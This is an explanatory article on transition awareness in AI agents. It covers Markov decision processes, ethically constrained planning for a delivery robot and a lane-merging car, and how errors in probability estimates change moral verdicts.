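# Transition awareness in AI agents: estimating what an action will change, and what follows when the estimate is wrong

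## What it means for an agent to know what its actions will probably do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a robot, the software that steers a car, or a chatbot that can edit a company's files. An agent is transition-aware when it has an estimate of how likely each of its available actions is to cause each change in the world, including changes that affect people. The term comes from machine ethics, the study of how to make automated systems act acceptably. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) introduced it for agents that can reason about how their actions are likely to change the situation of others.

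"Awareness" here means only that an agent contains information about what its actions will probably do, and it doesn't imply consciousness. A table of probabilities that feeds a motor controller qualifies. The information can take several forms within the agent and can be wrong in several ways.

### A delivery robot and its Markov decision process

Suppose a delivery robot can take either a crowded corridor or a slow, safe route. The corridor saves time, a gain of 10, but the robot may injure someone there, a loss of 1,000. The safe route has a gain of 0. The true probability of an injury in the corridor is 0.02 per trip, but the robot estimates it at 0.005.

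The usual way to write down a choice like this is a Markov decision process, which, as Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, set it out, has four parts: states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, as far as the model represents it. "At the junction, parcel on board, corridor crowded" is one state; "parcel delivered, someone injured" is another. The actions are the two routes. The reward function supplies the 10, the 0 and the cost of 1,000. The transition function gives, for every state s, action a and possible next state s′, the probability T(s, a, s′) that the action leads from the one state to the other. From the junction it looks like this:

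| Action | Next state | True probability | Robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Delivered, someone injured | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Corridor | Delivered, nobody injured | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| Slow route | Delivered, nobody injured | 1 | 1 |

"Markov" refers to the assumption that an action's outcome depends only on the present state, not on how that state was reached. If the robot's worn brakes affect the risk, the state has to include their condition.

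A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. "Always take the corridor" is a policy. Every policy π has a value function, the expected total of future rewards starting from each state:

V(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × [R(s, π(s), s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′

For each possible next state, the formula adds the immediate reward R to the value of that state, multiplies the sum by the probability of reaching that state, and totals the results. The factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The robot's errand ends after one step, so γ has no effect there. Because the probabilities multiply every term, an error in them carries over into the value and the choice of action based on it.

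The true transition function, T, is a fact about the world once the designers have settled on a list of states and actions, but the robot has only an estimate of it. That estimate belongs to the robot's world model, which is whatever in an agent predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Nashed and colleagues call the model's faithfulness to the world the "most important and most fallible assumption" in this kind of decision making. A planning program can often prove that its policy is the best one available, but the proof holds only relative to the model. With its inaccurate figure, the robot ranks the corridor above the slow route, which is actually better.

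The true probability of an outcome also depends on how finely the agent describes the starting state. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a command to shut down a computer, which works with probability 0.9 and leaves the machine running with probability 0.1. An expert who can tell in advance which machines will hang has a finer description of the starting state, so for her the command's outcome is certain in each case. Likewise, the robot's 0.02 is the risk for "crowded corridor" as a whole. A robot that tracked every walker would split that state into many, each with its own true probability, and some would be far more dangerous than others.

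Deciding what the robot ought to do requires an ethical evaluation as well as probabilities. The evaluation uses the predicted outcomes to judge an action, for example as permitted, forbidden or best. One kind of evaluation multiplies the good or harm in each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for everyone it counts, and favours the action with the highest total. Another kind forbids any action whose risk to someone exceeds a set limit, however much others would gain. Both kinds rely on the agent's estimate and cannot correct it on their own.

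### Three senses of being aware of a probability

In the plainest sense, an agent knows what its actions will probably do when its model contains a probability that other people can inspect. For example, a line in the robot's software sets the chance of injury in a crowded corridor at 0.005. Nashed and colleagues used this sense in 2021 and tied it to responsibility: given the transition model, an investigator can work out whether the system had full knowledge of what its action might lead to. An engineer can also use the model in advance, for instance to compute how likely a policy is to reach a particular bad state within a year. The 2023 paper by Nashed and colleagues recommends that check with reservations, since it is hard to list all the bad states and people have poor intuitions about likelihoods.

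A probability can also be implicit in behaviour. Suppose the robot is offered smaller and smaller gains for taking the corridor, and it switches to the slow route when the gain falls to 5. If it counts an injury as a loss of 1,000, it is acting as if the probability of injury were 0.005, whether or not it stores that number. Many agents are like this. They learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, and nobody writes down a transition function for them. Yet Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent reliably reaches a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, its policy alone determines an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. They make no claim about whether the agent uses that information to plan, or about what it "knows" in any deeper sense. The approximation may also be more accurate for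 some transitions than for others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines which individual transitions an agent models well.

Finally, an agent may be able to state the probability when someone asks. This was rarely a separate ability before language models, because a robot that could report a probability read it from its own model. A language model produces its answer to "how likely is an injury?" and its choice of route as separate pieces of text, which may not agree.

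An agent can be aware in one of these senses and not in another. A robot may have the figure 0.005 stored in a file and still take the corridor because a fixed rule sends it by the shortest route, so the figure plays no part in its choice of route. A robot that learned by trial and error may avoid the corridor at busy hours even though it has no stored figure and cannot answer questions. Good behaviour does not guarantee an implied probability either. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can perform perfectly on goals that look only one step ahead while its policy is consistent with any transition probabilities, so an observer cannot recover the probabilities from the policy.

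Among language models the mismatch is a matter of experiment. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, steer through a grid of walls to a goal behind a locked door, where a move into a wall leaves the player in place. In three cases that they offer as illustrations, the model correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that a direction was blocked, and it chose that direction anyway. Three hand-picked cases establish that this happens and say little about how often. A larger count points the same way. As the model reasoned, its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those changes all six of its reports about the current state stayed correct throughout. (They use "belief" as a label for measurements, and say that it is no evidence of subjective experience.)

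An agent's action can also contain information that its words leave out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of patients from four diagnostic tasks. They asked for the probability of illness in one session and for a decision to diagnose, rule out or defer in another. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about whether a patient was ill, the decision would not help an observer predict illness among patients with the same stated probability. It did help in all 16 pairings of model and task. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 percent for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

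Stronger models' stated probabilities and decisions seem to be more consistent with each other. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models it could, and the probability the model gave when simply asked provided over 90 percent of the predictive power. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference, with stated and acted-on probabilities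 closer together in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than in Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6.

These last results are encouraging, but the probabilities in the medical tasks and in Werewolf are about hidden facts, such as whether a patient is ill or a player is the werewolf, not about what the model's own action will change. Agreement on hidden facts could plausibly carry over to the effects of actions, but the experiments do not test this.

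The question of which sense counts as knowledge is partly philosophical. On the interpretationist view, which Smolin and Wilder use as their starting point without endorsing it, a system has a belief exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Only behaviour matters on this view, so a number in an unread file is irrelevant. The file still matters to someone assigning blame after an accident, because it records what the designers could have looked up.

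An agent can be transition-aware in every sense and still be inaccurate. The delivery robot may store an estimate of 0.005, act on it and report it when asked, even though the estimate is wrong by a factor of four.

### Four kinds of error

In the example so far, the robot's list of outcomes is complete, but one of the probabilities is wrong. In principle this is the easiest error to fix, because the estimate can be compared with observed frequencies. A good match between the two is called calibration. In practice, rare harms can take many trips to detect. At the true rate of 0.02, a robot has better than a one-in-three chance of completing 50 trips without hurting anyone, and that record can seem to support the lower estimate. As a precaution that doesn't require waiting for more data, Nashed and colleagues describe running the policy under a range of transition functions to see whether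 it still performs acceptably.

An agent cannot learn the probability of an outcome by counting if its model leaves that outcome out. If the robot can also block a fire exit, but no state in its model includes a blocked exit, it plans as if the probability were zero. The standard Markov decision process assumes a decision maker who knows all the states and actions, and Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, build a version without that assumption. (Their "aware" means only that a state or action is on the decision maker's list, which is a weaker condition than having a probability for it.) In their version, the agent can spend a turn exploring for new actions, but if the chance of discovery is too low, it may never learn to act nearly as well as it could. They consider missing states less of a problem than missing actions, because an agent can add a new state to its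 list after landing in it. That is reasonable for a video game, but when the missing state is an injury or a blocked exit, the agent discovers it only after someone has been hurt or put at risk.

An agent can also have every transition probability right but misjudge which state it is in. If the robot's camera misses the people in the corridor, the robot uses the risk for an empty corridor. The remedy in the literature is for the agent to assign a probability to each state it might be in and average its predictions using those probabilities, which together are called a belief state. Suppose the risk of injury is 0.001 in an empty corridor and 0.02 in a full one, and the robot puts the chance that the corridor is empty at 0.9. Its predicted risk is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.0029. If the corridor is full, the real risk is about seven times that, even though both transition probabilities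 are correct.

The fourth error is to mistake a correlation for an effect. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates it with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A program learns from recordings of a player who knew where the prize was, so the box the player opens nearly always holds the prize. If the program then chooses a box itself and treats that choice as it treated the player's, it will infer that the prize is inside, although its choice is unrelated to where the prize is. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such inferences delusions and traces them to hidden factors that influence both the actions and the outcomes in the data. The delivery robot's 0.005 could have the same origin. If the staff used to send it through the corridor only when they could see that the crowd was thin, the records will contain few injuries, and more such records will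 keep confirming the figure.

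## A merging car with a hand-written model of other drivers

Two lanes of traffic narrow to one at roadworks. A self-driving car near the front of the lane with right of way can continue, which gets it through sooner but blocks the car in the other lane, or it can let that car go first. Either choice affects how long other people wait, so the car needs predictions about drivers it doesn't control. Nashed and colleagues used a version of this case in their 2021 paper on transition awareness, in which engineers write the predictions by hand.

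### The best policy that passes a moral test

The car's design comes from a companion paper of the same year. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, define an ethically compliant autonomous system as a combination of three parts. A decision-making model, here a Markov decision process, describes the task and contains no ethics. An ethical context holds whatever information the moral test needs. A moral principle, ρ, takes a policy and returns true or false. The system then solves

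maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) being true

In other words, it discards every policy that fails the moral test and picks the one that does the task best from the rest.

The simplest test in that paper, loosely modelled on divine command theory, needs only a list of forbidden states. A policy passes if none of its actions could lead to one. The "price of morality" is the largest loss in value, over all states, from requiring the policy to pass. On three simulated driving routes, forbidding high speed reduced the value of the car's policy by roughly 15 to 20 percent.

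A designer could instead put the ethics into the reward function by subtracting points for bad conduct. Svegliato and colleagues object that this forces the designer to decide how much harm a saved minute is worth, and that small changes to a reward can produce large changes in behaviour. They had seven planning and robotics experts try both methods on the same requirement. The car could drive fast in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average, and it could never drive fast in heavy traffic. With a separate moral constraint, all the experts produced policies that met the requirement, taking 24 minutes on average. Editing the reward took them 45 minutes on average, and most of the resulting policies broke the requirement or did the task badly.

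The study had a small sample of seven people. The experimenters gave each of them a finished model of the city, so the study measures how reliably people can write down a moral requirement, but not whether the car's probabilities are right. According to the paper's ethics statement, a system's compliance is only as good as its model and its ethical context.

When every policy fails the test, the system is "unrealizable" and the program returns no policy. Nashed and colleagues see this as a benefit, because it gives engineers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution.

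Researchers still use the architecture. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, states the norms in a formal logic of obligation and looks for the policy that best accomplishes the mission without violating the norms.

### What the car has to know about other people

Utilitarianism, unlike a list of forbidden states, requires a model of others because it adds up welfare across a set of people. Someone has to specify who belongs to that set, called the moral community. Nashed and colleagues classify machines by how they represent it. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably only because its engineers built it carefully. An explicit ethical agent reasons about the ethics of its actions, and it is "inclusive" if it models every member of the community, "selective" if it models some, and "exclusive" if it models none.

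They also classify agents by what those models contain:

| Kind of agent | What it has a model of | In the merging case |
|---|---|---|
| State-aware | The states other people may be in | Where another driver is in the queue, and whether she is moving |
| Value-aware | How good each state is for them | How much longer she can expect to wait |
| Transition-aware | How the agent's own actions may change their states | The chance that she has to stop if the car continues |

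Value-aware and transition-aware agents are always state-aware too, since any value or change must be that of some state. Joint planning goes beyond all three by having one program plan for everybody together. It is the most accurate approach but usually takes too much computing time.

On this definition, transition awareness concerns only effects on others. This is narrower than the sense that applied to the delivery robot, whose transition estimates covered everything its actions might change, including its own position. For example, a car that obeys the forbidden-states rule uses its own transition function, T, at every step, but Nashed and colleagues would not call it transition-aware because it has no model of other drivers.

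Their transition-aware ethical context has four parts:

- The community model gives each other driver i a set of states Sᵢ and a value function Vᵢ, which is the welfare she can expect from each state.
- The impact function fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) is the probability that the car's change from state s to state s′ will cause driver i to change from sᵢ to sᵢ′.
- The correspondence function pᵢ(s, sᵢ) is the probability that driver i is in state sᵢ, given that the car is in state s.
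- The tolerance τ is how far an action may fall short of the moral principle and still pass.

The car and the other driver have separate lists of states, and the correspondence function links them. For instance, if the car is at the front of the left lane, nobody else can be there, so the engineer enters a probability of zero. The impact function encodes similar common sense about movement. If the car merges, every driver behind it in the lane moves up one place.

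The value functions are also assumptions. In the merging example, the engineers assume that all drivers share the car's goal of getting through quickly, so they can reuse the car's value function for everyone. A driver taking a sick child to hospital then has the same welfare in the model as any other driver at the same point in the queue. The engineers also choose who belongs to the community. It could reasonably include cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers, but the example includes only other motorists.

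### One driver with two states

The moral principles compare two quantities. The first is the other driver's current expected value, her welfare as things stand:

V̂ᵢ(s) = Σ pᵢ(s, sᵢ) × Vᵢ(sᵢ), summed over her possible states sᵢ

The second is her future expected value if the car takes action a:

V̌ᵢᵃ(s) = Σ pᵢ(s, sᵢ) Σ T(s, a, s′) Σ fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) × Vᵢ(sᵢ′), summed over sᵢ, s′ and sᵢ′

The terms of the second formula represent, from left to right, where she may be now, where the action may take the car, where that may take her, and how good it is for her to be there.

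Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver in the other lane is either rolling, with a value of −2, or stopped, with a value of −6, measured in time steps of waiting. The car's sensors are imperfect, so its correspondence function gives a probability of 0.7 that she is rolling and 0.3 that she is stopped. Her current expected value is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−6) = −3.2.

If the car continues, it merges with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays in its lane. If it allows her in, it stays in its lane for certain. The invented impact function is:

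| The car's move | Driver now | Probability that she is rolling next | Probability that she is stopped next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | Rolling | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Merges | Stopped | 0 | 1 |
| Stays in lane | Rolling | 1 | 0 |
| Stays in lane | Stopped | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the car merges. If she was rolling, her expected value becomes 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × (−6), or −5. If she was stopped, it stays at −6. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives −5.3. The same steps give −2.6 if the car stays in its lane. The future expected values for the two actions are therefore:

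- Continue: 0.9 × (−5.3) + 0.1 × (−2.6) = −5.03
- Allow: −2.6

### The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism

The paper's version of the Golden Rule limits how much worse off the car may leave anyone. A policy passes if, in every state s and for every driver i,

V̂ᵢ(s) − V̌ᵢᵃ(s) ≤ τ, where a is the action that the policy takes in s

In the example, continuing lowers the driver's expected value by 1.83, from −3.2 to −5.03, while letting her in raises it by 0.6. The car has to let her in if its tolerance is 1, but it may continue if its tolerance is 2.

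The formula is a loose version of "treat others as you would want them to treat you", because it doesn't include what the car or its passengers would want in the other driver's place. It also omits the time step that passes during the move. If a driver expected to wait three more steps before the move and still expects to wait three more after it, she has lost a step, but the formula puts her loss at zero. Even a car with zero tolerance may therefore delay other drivers a little.

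Under the act-utilitarian principle, the car adds up the future expected values of all the drivers in the community for each action. A policy passes if, in every state, the total for its action is within τ of the highest total available. With one driver, allowing has the higher total, −2.6, and continuing falls short of it by 2.43. At a tolerance of τ = 2, the Golden Rule permits the car to continue and act utilitarianism forbids it, although both use the same predictions. They disagree because the Golden Rule compares the action with the driver's present situation, while act utilitarianism compares it with the best available action.

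Suppose a second driver is waiting behind the car, with a current expected value of −3. His value rises to −2 if the car continues and falls to −4 if it lets the first driver in. The utilitarian totals are now −7.03 for continuing and −6.6 for letting the first driver in. Letting him in is still better, but a tolerance of 0.43 is enough to permit continuing. Under the Golden Rule, continuing lowers the first driver's value by 1.83, and letting him in lowers the second driver's value by 1. If the tolerance is below 1, both actions fail and the system is unrealizable.

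The act-utilitarian version is always realizable, since some action always has the highest total, but it sets no limit on what one driver may lose if others gain enough. The Golden Rule does set a limit. It also lets engineers add or remove one driver's model without changing the verdicts about the others, which Nashed and colleagues consider an advantage.

In the merging case, the moral community consists of the other vehicles, so the utilitarian total excludes delay to the car's own passengers. That delay matters only through the task. A classical utilitarian would include the passengers in the total. The paper's rule gives priority to the total for other people and lets the car pursue its task only within the tolerance.

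### The lane-merging experiment

Nashed and colleagues tested the principles in a small simulation with up to two vehicles in each lane. A vehicle's state records whether it is moving, its lane, its place in the queue, and how many vehicles still have to merge from each lane. There are 72 combinations, plus a goal state for a vehicle that has merged. Every vehicle loses one point per time step until it reaches the single lane. One lane tends to clear faster, and moving lanes have an advantage over stationary ones. Without a moral constraint, the car always continues.

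They then varied the tolerance and noted what the car did at several key states where it had a choice:

| Principle | No policy passes | Always allow | Mixed | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Never | 0 to 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | Never | Never | 0 to 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, added accident risk | 0 to 0.50 | Never | Never | 0.50 and above |

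These thresholds are small. Under the Golden Rule, a car that is allowed to delay each other driver by about half a time step behaves exactly like a car with no ethics in the states examined. The tolerance therefore determines whether the principle has any effect here, even though it looks like a minor setting to help the program find a solution.

Even at zero tolerance, the Golden Rule also doesn't make the car allow every time. The omitted time step may be part of the reason. If delaying another driver by one step counts as no loss, continuing will sometimes pass the strictest version of the test, and the car prefers to continue when that passes.

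In the accident variant, some states carry an extra probability of causing a crash. Below a tolerance of 0.50, at least one state has no action with an acceptably low expected harm, so the program stops without producing a policy. Nashed and colleagues present this as the principle working properly, since no safe policy is available. At 0.50 and above, the car always continues, and no tolerance yields a mixture. An engineer who raised the tolerance until the program produced a policy would therefore end up using the least considerate policy in the table on the more dangerous road.

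The tolerance also has to cover delay and injury in a single unit. Suppose an accident is as bad for the other driver as a delay of 1,000 time steps (an invented figure). If nothing else about her situation changes, a tolerance of 0.50 then permits an accident risk of 1 in 2,000 per move. Nashed and colleagues warn that an additive tolerance makes sense only relative to the scale of the value functions. They suggest rescaling where those scales differ from person to person, but that doesn't settle how much delay is as bad as an injury.

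A higher tolerance doesn't always reduce the price of morality. At some points the utilitarian car switched to a policy that did the task better, but the price stayed the same because it depends only on the state with the largest loss, and the improvement came in other states. According to the paper, it is still difficult to predict which policy a given tolerance will produce.

All this requires a lot of arithmetic. For the Golden Rule, the number of operations has an upper bound of

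|A| × |S| × |M| × (|Sᵢ| + 3|S||Sᵢ|² + 4)

where |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of the car's states, |M| the number of other drivers, and |Sᵢ| the number of states for each of them. With two actions, four drivers and 100 states each, that comes to about 2.4 billion. If the car and the other drivers all have equally many states, doubling that number multiplies the work by about 16.

In practice the program took far less time than the bound allows. It generated policies for a problem of about that size in under a second, because most conceivable transitions have zero probability and it can skip them. The largest problem in the timing tests had 14 vehicles with more than 1,700 states each.

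A principle that needs no transition estimates takes far less computation. The paper includes one based on the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules as if they didn't know their own position. It requires the value of the car's situation to be within a set tolerance of the value of any other driver's situation that differs only in "veiled" respects, such as the lane. For the same 100-state problem, its bound is about 120,000 operations. The principle uses information about how well off people are, but not about how the car's actions will affect them. With the lane veiled, it yields no policy when the tolerance is below 1.69, and above that the car always continues.

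### Removing what the car knows about its effects

The paper's most informative result is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. Nashed and colleagues replaced the impact functions, the correspondence functions, or both with uniform versions, which treat all possibilities as equally likely and so contain no information.

| Uniform function | Act utilitarianism | Golden Rule |
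|---|---|---|
| Neither | Allow below 1.80, mixed up to 3.80, then continue | Mixed below 0.48, then continue |
| Correspondence | Mixed below 23.43, then continue | No policy below 60, then continue |
| Impact | Always continue | Always continue |
| Both | Always continue | Always continue |

With a uniform impact function, the car continues at every tolerance, including zero. The paper remarks only that both principles need the two functions in order to reason about outcomes, but the formula for future expected value shows how the constraint loses its force. Suppose driver i has n states. A uniform impact function gives each of them a probability of 1/n as her next state, whatever the car does. The innermost sum, Σ fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) × Vᵢ(sᵢ′), is then just the plain average of her values over all n states. Call it V̄ᵢ. It doesn't depend on s, s′ or sᵢ, so it can move to the front of the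 formula:

V̌ᵢᵃ(s) = V̄ᵢ × Σ pᵢ(s, sᵢ) × Σ T(s, a, s′) = V̄ᵢ × 1 × 1 = V̄ᵢ

The two remaining sums each equal 1, because the driver must be in some state now and the car must end up in some state next. The result therefore no longer depends on the action a. In the invented example, the driver's future expected value is −4, the average of −2 and −6, whether the car continues or lets her in.

This completely explains the result for act utilitarianism. If every action has the same total, every action is a best action, and the principle rules nothing out. The car is free to do its task as well as it can, so it continues.

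Under the Golden Rule, equal future values mean that either all actions pass or all fail, but they don't determine which. In the example, the driver's current expected value is −3.2 and the uniform prediction is −4, a loss of 0.8. At any tolerance below 0.8, both actions would therefore fail and no policy would exist. Yet the experiment gave "always continue" at every tolerance from zero up. This requires the uniform prediction to be at least as good as every driver's current expected value in every state of the car. That seems unlikely if the prediction is an average over all of a driver's states, since a driver at the front of the queue is better off than average.

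One possible explanation is that the experimenters spread the probability over all pairs of present and next states instead of over next states alone. This fits their description of the replacement as a uniform belief over transitions. The example has four such pairs, each with a probability of 0.25, so the prediction becomes 0.25 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−6), or −2. That is better than −3.2, so both actions pass at zero tolerance. With more states, the prediction moves closer to zero, the best value any driver can have. This explanation is a guess about the code, but on either reading the impact function no longer distinguishes one action from another.

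With the uniform correspondence function, the car can still predict what its moves do to a driver in any given state, but it cannot tell which state she is in. It gives weight to impossible combinations, such as two cars in the same place at the front of the same lane, and applies the impact function to them. Act utilitarianism still yields a policy, because a loss that appears under every action cancels out when the car compares totals. The Golden Rule compares each driver's future with her present, so the loss does not cancel, and one unavoidable loss to one driver in one state eliminates every policy.

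Nashed and colleagues do not explain the figure of 60. It corresponds to 60 time steps of waiting in a simulation with at most four vehicles. With the intact model, a tolerance of 3.80 was always enough to leave the car's behavior unrestricted. A predicted loss as large as 60 probably comes from the impossible combinations.

An engineer would notice a useless correspondence function more easily than a useless impact function. With a useless correspondence function, a Golden Rule car produces no policy until someone sets an absurd tolerance. If the impact function is useless instead, the car produces a policy straight away, and that policy satisfies the moral principle as written even though a car with no ethics would follow the same one. When both functions are uniform, the impact failure hides the correspondence failure. Every next state is equally likely whatever the driver's present state,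 so it no longer matters that the car doesn't know the present state.

The ablation removes all the information at once. An engineer is more likely to write an impact function that is roughly right but overestimates how often other drivers brake, and the experiment doesn't test that case. The experiment also ran entirely in simulation and didn't compare the predictions with the behavior of real drivers.

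### Whether the impact function describes a cause

In the definition, the car's move "will cause" the other driver's, but nothing in the mathematics ensures that it does. The impact function is a table of numbers written by an engineer, and it describes causes only if the engineer was right about them.

An engineer who filled in the table from recordings of human traffic could repeat the mistake from the prize and frog example, because people often merge after they see the driver behind begin to slow down.

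The word "cause" also fits the formula badly. For V̌ to be an expected value, the impact function's probabilities over the driver's next states must add up to 1, so they must include changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because the car in front of her moved off. If the function included only changes the merging car caused, the probabilities would usually add up to less than 1. Because all the values here are negative, that would make her future look better than it is. The formula therefore needs a prediction of what she will do after the merging car's move, whatever the reason.

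Engineers can measure influence separately by making two predictions. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes a method that predicts another driver's behaviour with and without the merging car, and attributes the whole difference to the car. That comes closer to what people mean by causing a delay, and it would exclude delays that would have happened anyway. The method still relies on hand-written rules of thumb for how drivers respond, so its estimate of what the car caused is only as accurate as those rules.

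After an incident, people also ask what would have happened in that particular case if the car had waited. An impact function gives only the general probability. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) uses a structural causal model instead of the classic Markov decision process because analysts can use it to answer such questions. In this model, the next state is roughly a fixed function of the present state, the action and some chance factors, so an analyst can keep the chance factors from the actual incident and change only the action.

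Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, also apply structural causal models to Markov decision processes, but to explain the machine's own choices. They can test, for example, whether a particular transition probability in the model was a cause of the car's decision to stop behind a truck. Their analysis does not cover whether the stop caused trouble for anyone else.

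Another gap in the definition is that the impact function depends only on the car's states before and after the move, s and s′, and not on the action. Two actions that move the car from the same s to the same s′ therefore have the same predicted effect on everyone else. A gentle merge and a violent one both end with the car in the single lane, but only the violent one is likely to make the next driver brake hard. Flashing the headlights changes another driver's behaviour without moving the car.

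An engineer can fix this by adding details to the car's state, such as "merged abruptly" or "has just flashed its lights". Each added detail enlarges the state space and so requires more computation, and the engineer has to foresee which details will matter.

More recent driving software conditions its predictions directly on the car's own actions. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a learned model predicts how nearby vehicles will respond to each candidate manoeuvre, and the car can begin to merge in part to find out whether another driver will cooperate. In one simulated merge with an uncooperative driver, two comparison systems crashed after overestimating the chance that the driver would yield, while the new system completed the merge. This is only one example, but it shows that an optimistic error in this kind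 of estimate can lead to a crash. When the researchers removed the conditioning on the car's future actions, the system's predictions stayed ambiguous throughout the encounter and it drove too cautiously.

An agent can also do without an impact function. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses one shared state that describes the whole situation, including everything that matters to other people. The ordinary transition function takes the action as an input and predicts effects on others along with everything else. In the basic version, when the agent finishes its task, it receives its own reward plus a share of the welfare that others can expect from the state it leaves behind.

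That removes the problem of the missing action but creates two others. First, a shared description grows quickly with the number of drivers. Four drivers with 73 states each could require up to 28 million joint states, which is why Nashed and colleagues keep a separate, approximate model for each driver. Second, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use weights called "caring coefficients" to balance the agent's interests against everyone else's. These weights are the kind of exchange rate that Svegliato and colleagues wanted designers to avoid.

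Separate models also miss chain reactions. Suppose the car's merge makes one driver brake, and her braking makes the driver behind her brake. No term in the formula connects the two drivers, so the model includes the second driver's braking only if the engineer wrote it into that driver's impact function.

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) object to fixing so much in advance. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, they argue that people's ethical preferences differ, conflict and change, so a system should learn and negotiate them while it operates, within limits set by law and safety rules. In the merging car, this would mainly affect the value functions, the choice of principle and the tolerance. Drivers could negotiate how much delay is fair, but the car would still need to estimate accurately how much delay its merge will cause.

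## How an error in a probability changes a moral verdict

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on how the ethical evaluation uses it. The delivery robot is a convenient test case because only one of its numbers is wrong. It estimates the corridor's risk of injury at 0.005 per trip, when the true risk is 0.02.

### Expected value

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000 for an injury, the corridor has an expected value of 10 − 1,000p, where p is the probability of an injury. The slow route has a value of 0. The robot estimates p as 0.005, so it values the corridor at 10 − 5 = +5 and takes it. The true probability is 0.02, which makes the corridor worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the slow route is better. The error of 0.015 in the probability becomes an error of 15 in the value because p is multiplied by 1,000. The two routes are worth the same at p = 0.01. Below that the corridor is better, and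 above it the slow route is.

An error does no harm if the estimate and the true probability are on the same side of 0.01. A robot that estimates 0.001 when the truth is 0.008 is wrong by a factor of eight but still picks the better route. If it estimates 0.009 and the truth is 0.011, it wrongly takes the corridor, but it loses only 1 point per trip because the true probability is barely above 0.01.

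*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives the general rule. If each option's estimated value is off by at most ε, the agent will choose the best option whenever it beats the runner-up by more than 2ε. Otherwise, the agent may choose a worse option, but one whose value is at most 2ε below the best. The factor of two covers the case in which the agent underestimates the best option by ε and overestimates another by ε.

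An error that affects every option equally does not change their ranking. If the robot overestimated the risk on both routes by 0.01, it would still rank them the same way. Similarly, in the lane-merging ablation, a loss common to every action did not change how the act-utilitarian car compared them.

### Risk limits

Shared errors don't cancel when the evaluation compares each action with a fixed limit. Suppose the robot's designers set a limit on the risk of injury per trip. Whether its fourfold error matters depends on where the limit is:

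| Limit per trip | Verdict using the estimate, 0.005 | Verdict using the true risk, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 0.01 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 0.05 | Permitted | Permitted |

A much smaller error can reverse the verdict if the true probability is close to the limit. With a limit of 0.0195 and a true probability of 0.02, an estimate of 0.019 is only 5 percent too low, yet it turns a forbidden trip into a permitted one. Under an expected-value rule, an error this close to the threshold would lose little value, but a limit rules out any excess, however small. A designer who uses a limit therefore has to decide how much margin to leave for error.

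The limit is also hard to justify. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how a theory that absolutely forbids some kind of act should treat an act that only might be of that kind. If any chance above zero is enough to forbid the act, almost nothing is allowed, and if the theory requires certainty, the prohibition almost never applies. A limit in between avoids both problems, but then two acts can each be permissible while doing both is not. With a limit of 0.01 and a true risk of 0.009 per trip, the robot may make either of two trips but not both, because together they carry a risk of about 0.018.

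### A hundred trips

If each trip carries the same independent risk p of an injury, the chance of at least one injury in n trips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 100 trips, the robot's estimate of 0.5 percent per trip gives 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. The true risk of 2 percent per trip gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. An owner who would accept up to an even chance of an injury would therefore approve the 100 trips based on the robot's estimate, but would reject them if they knew the true risk.

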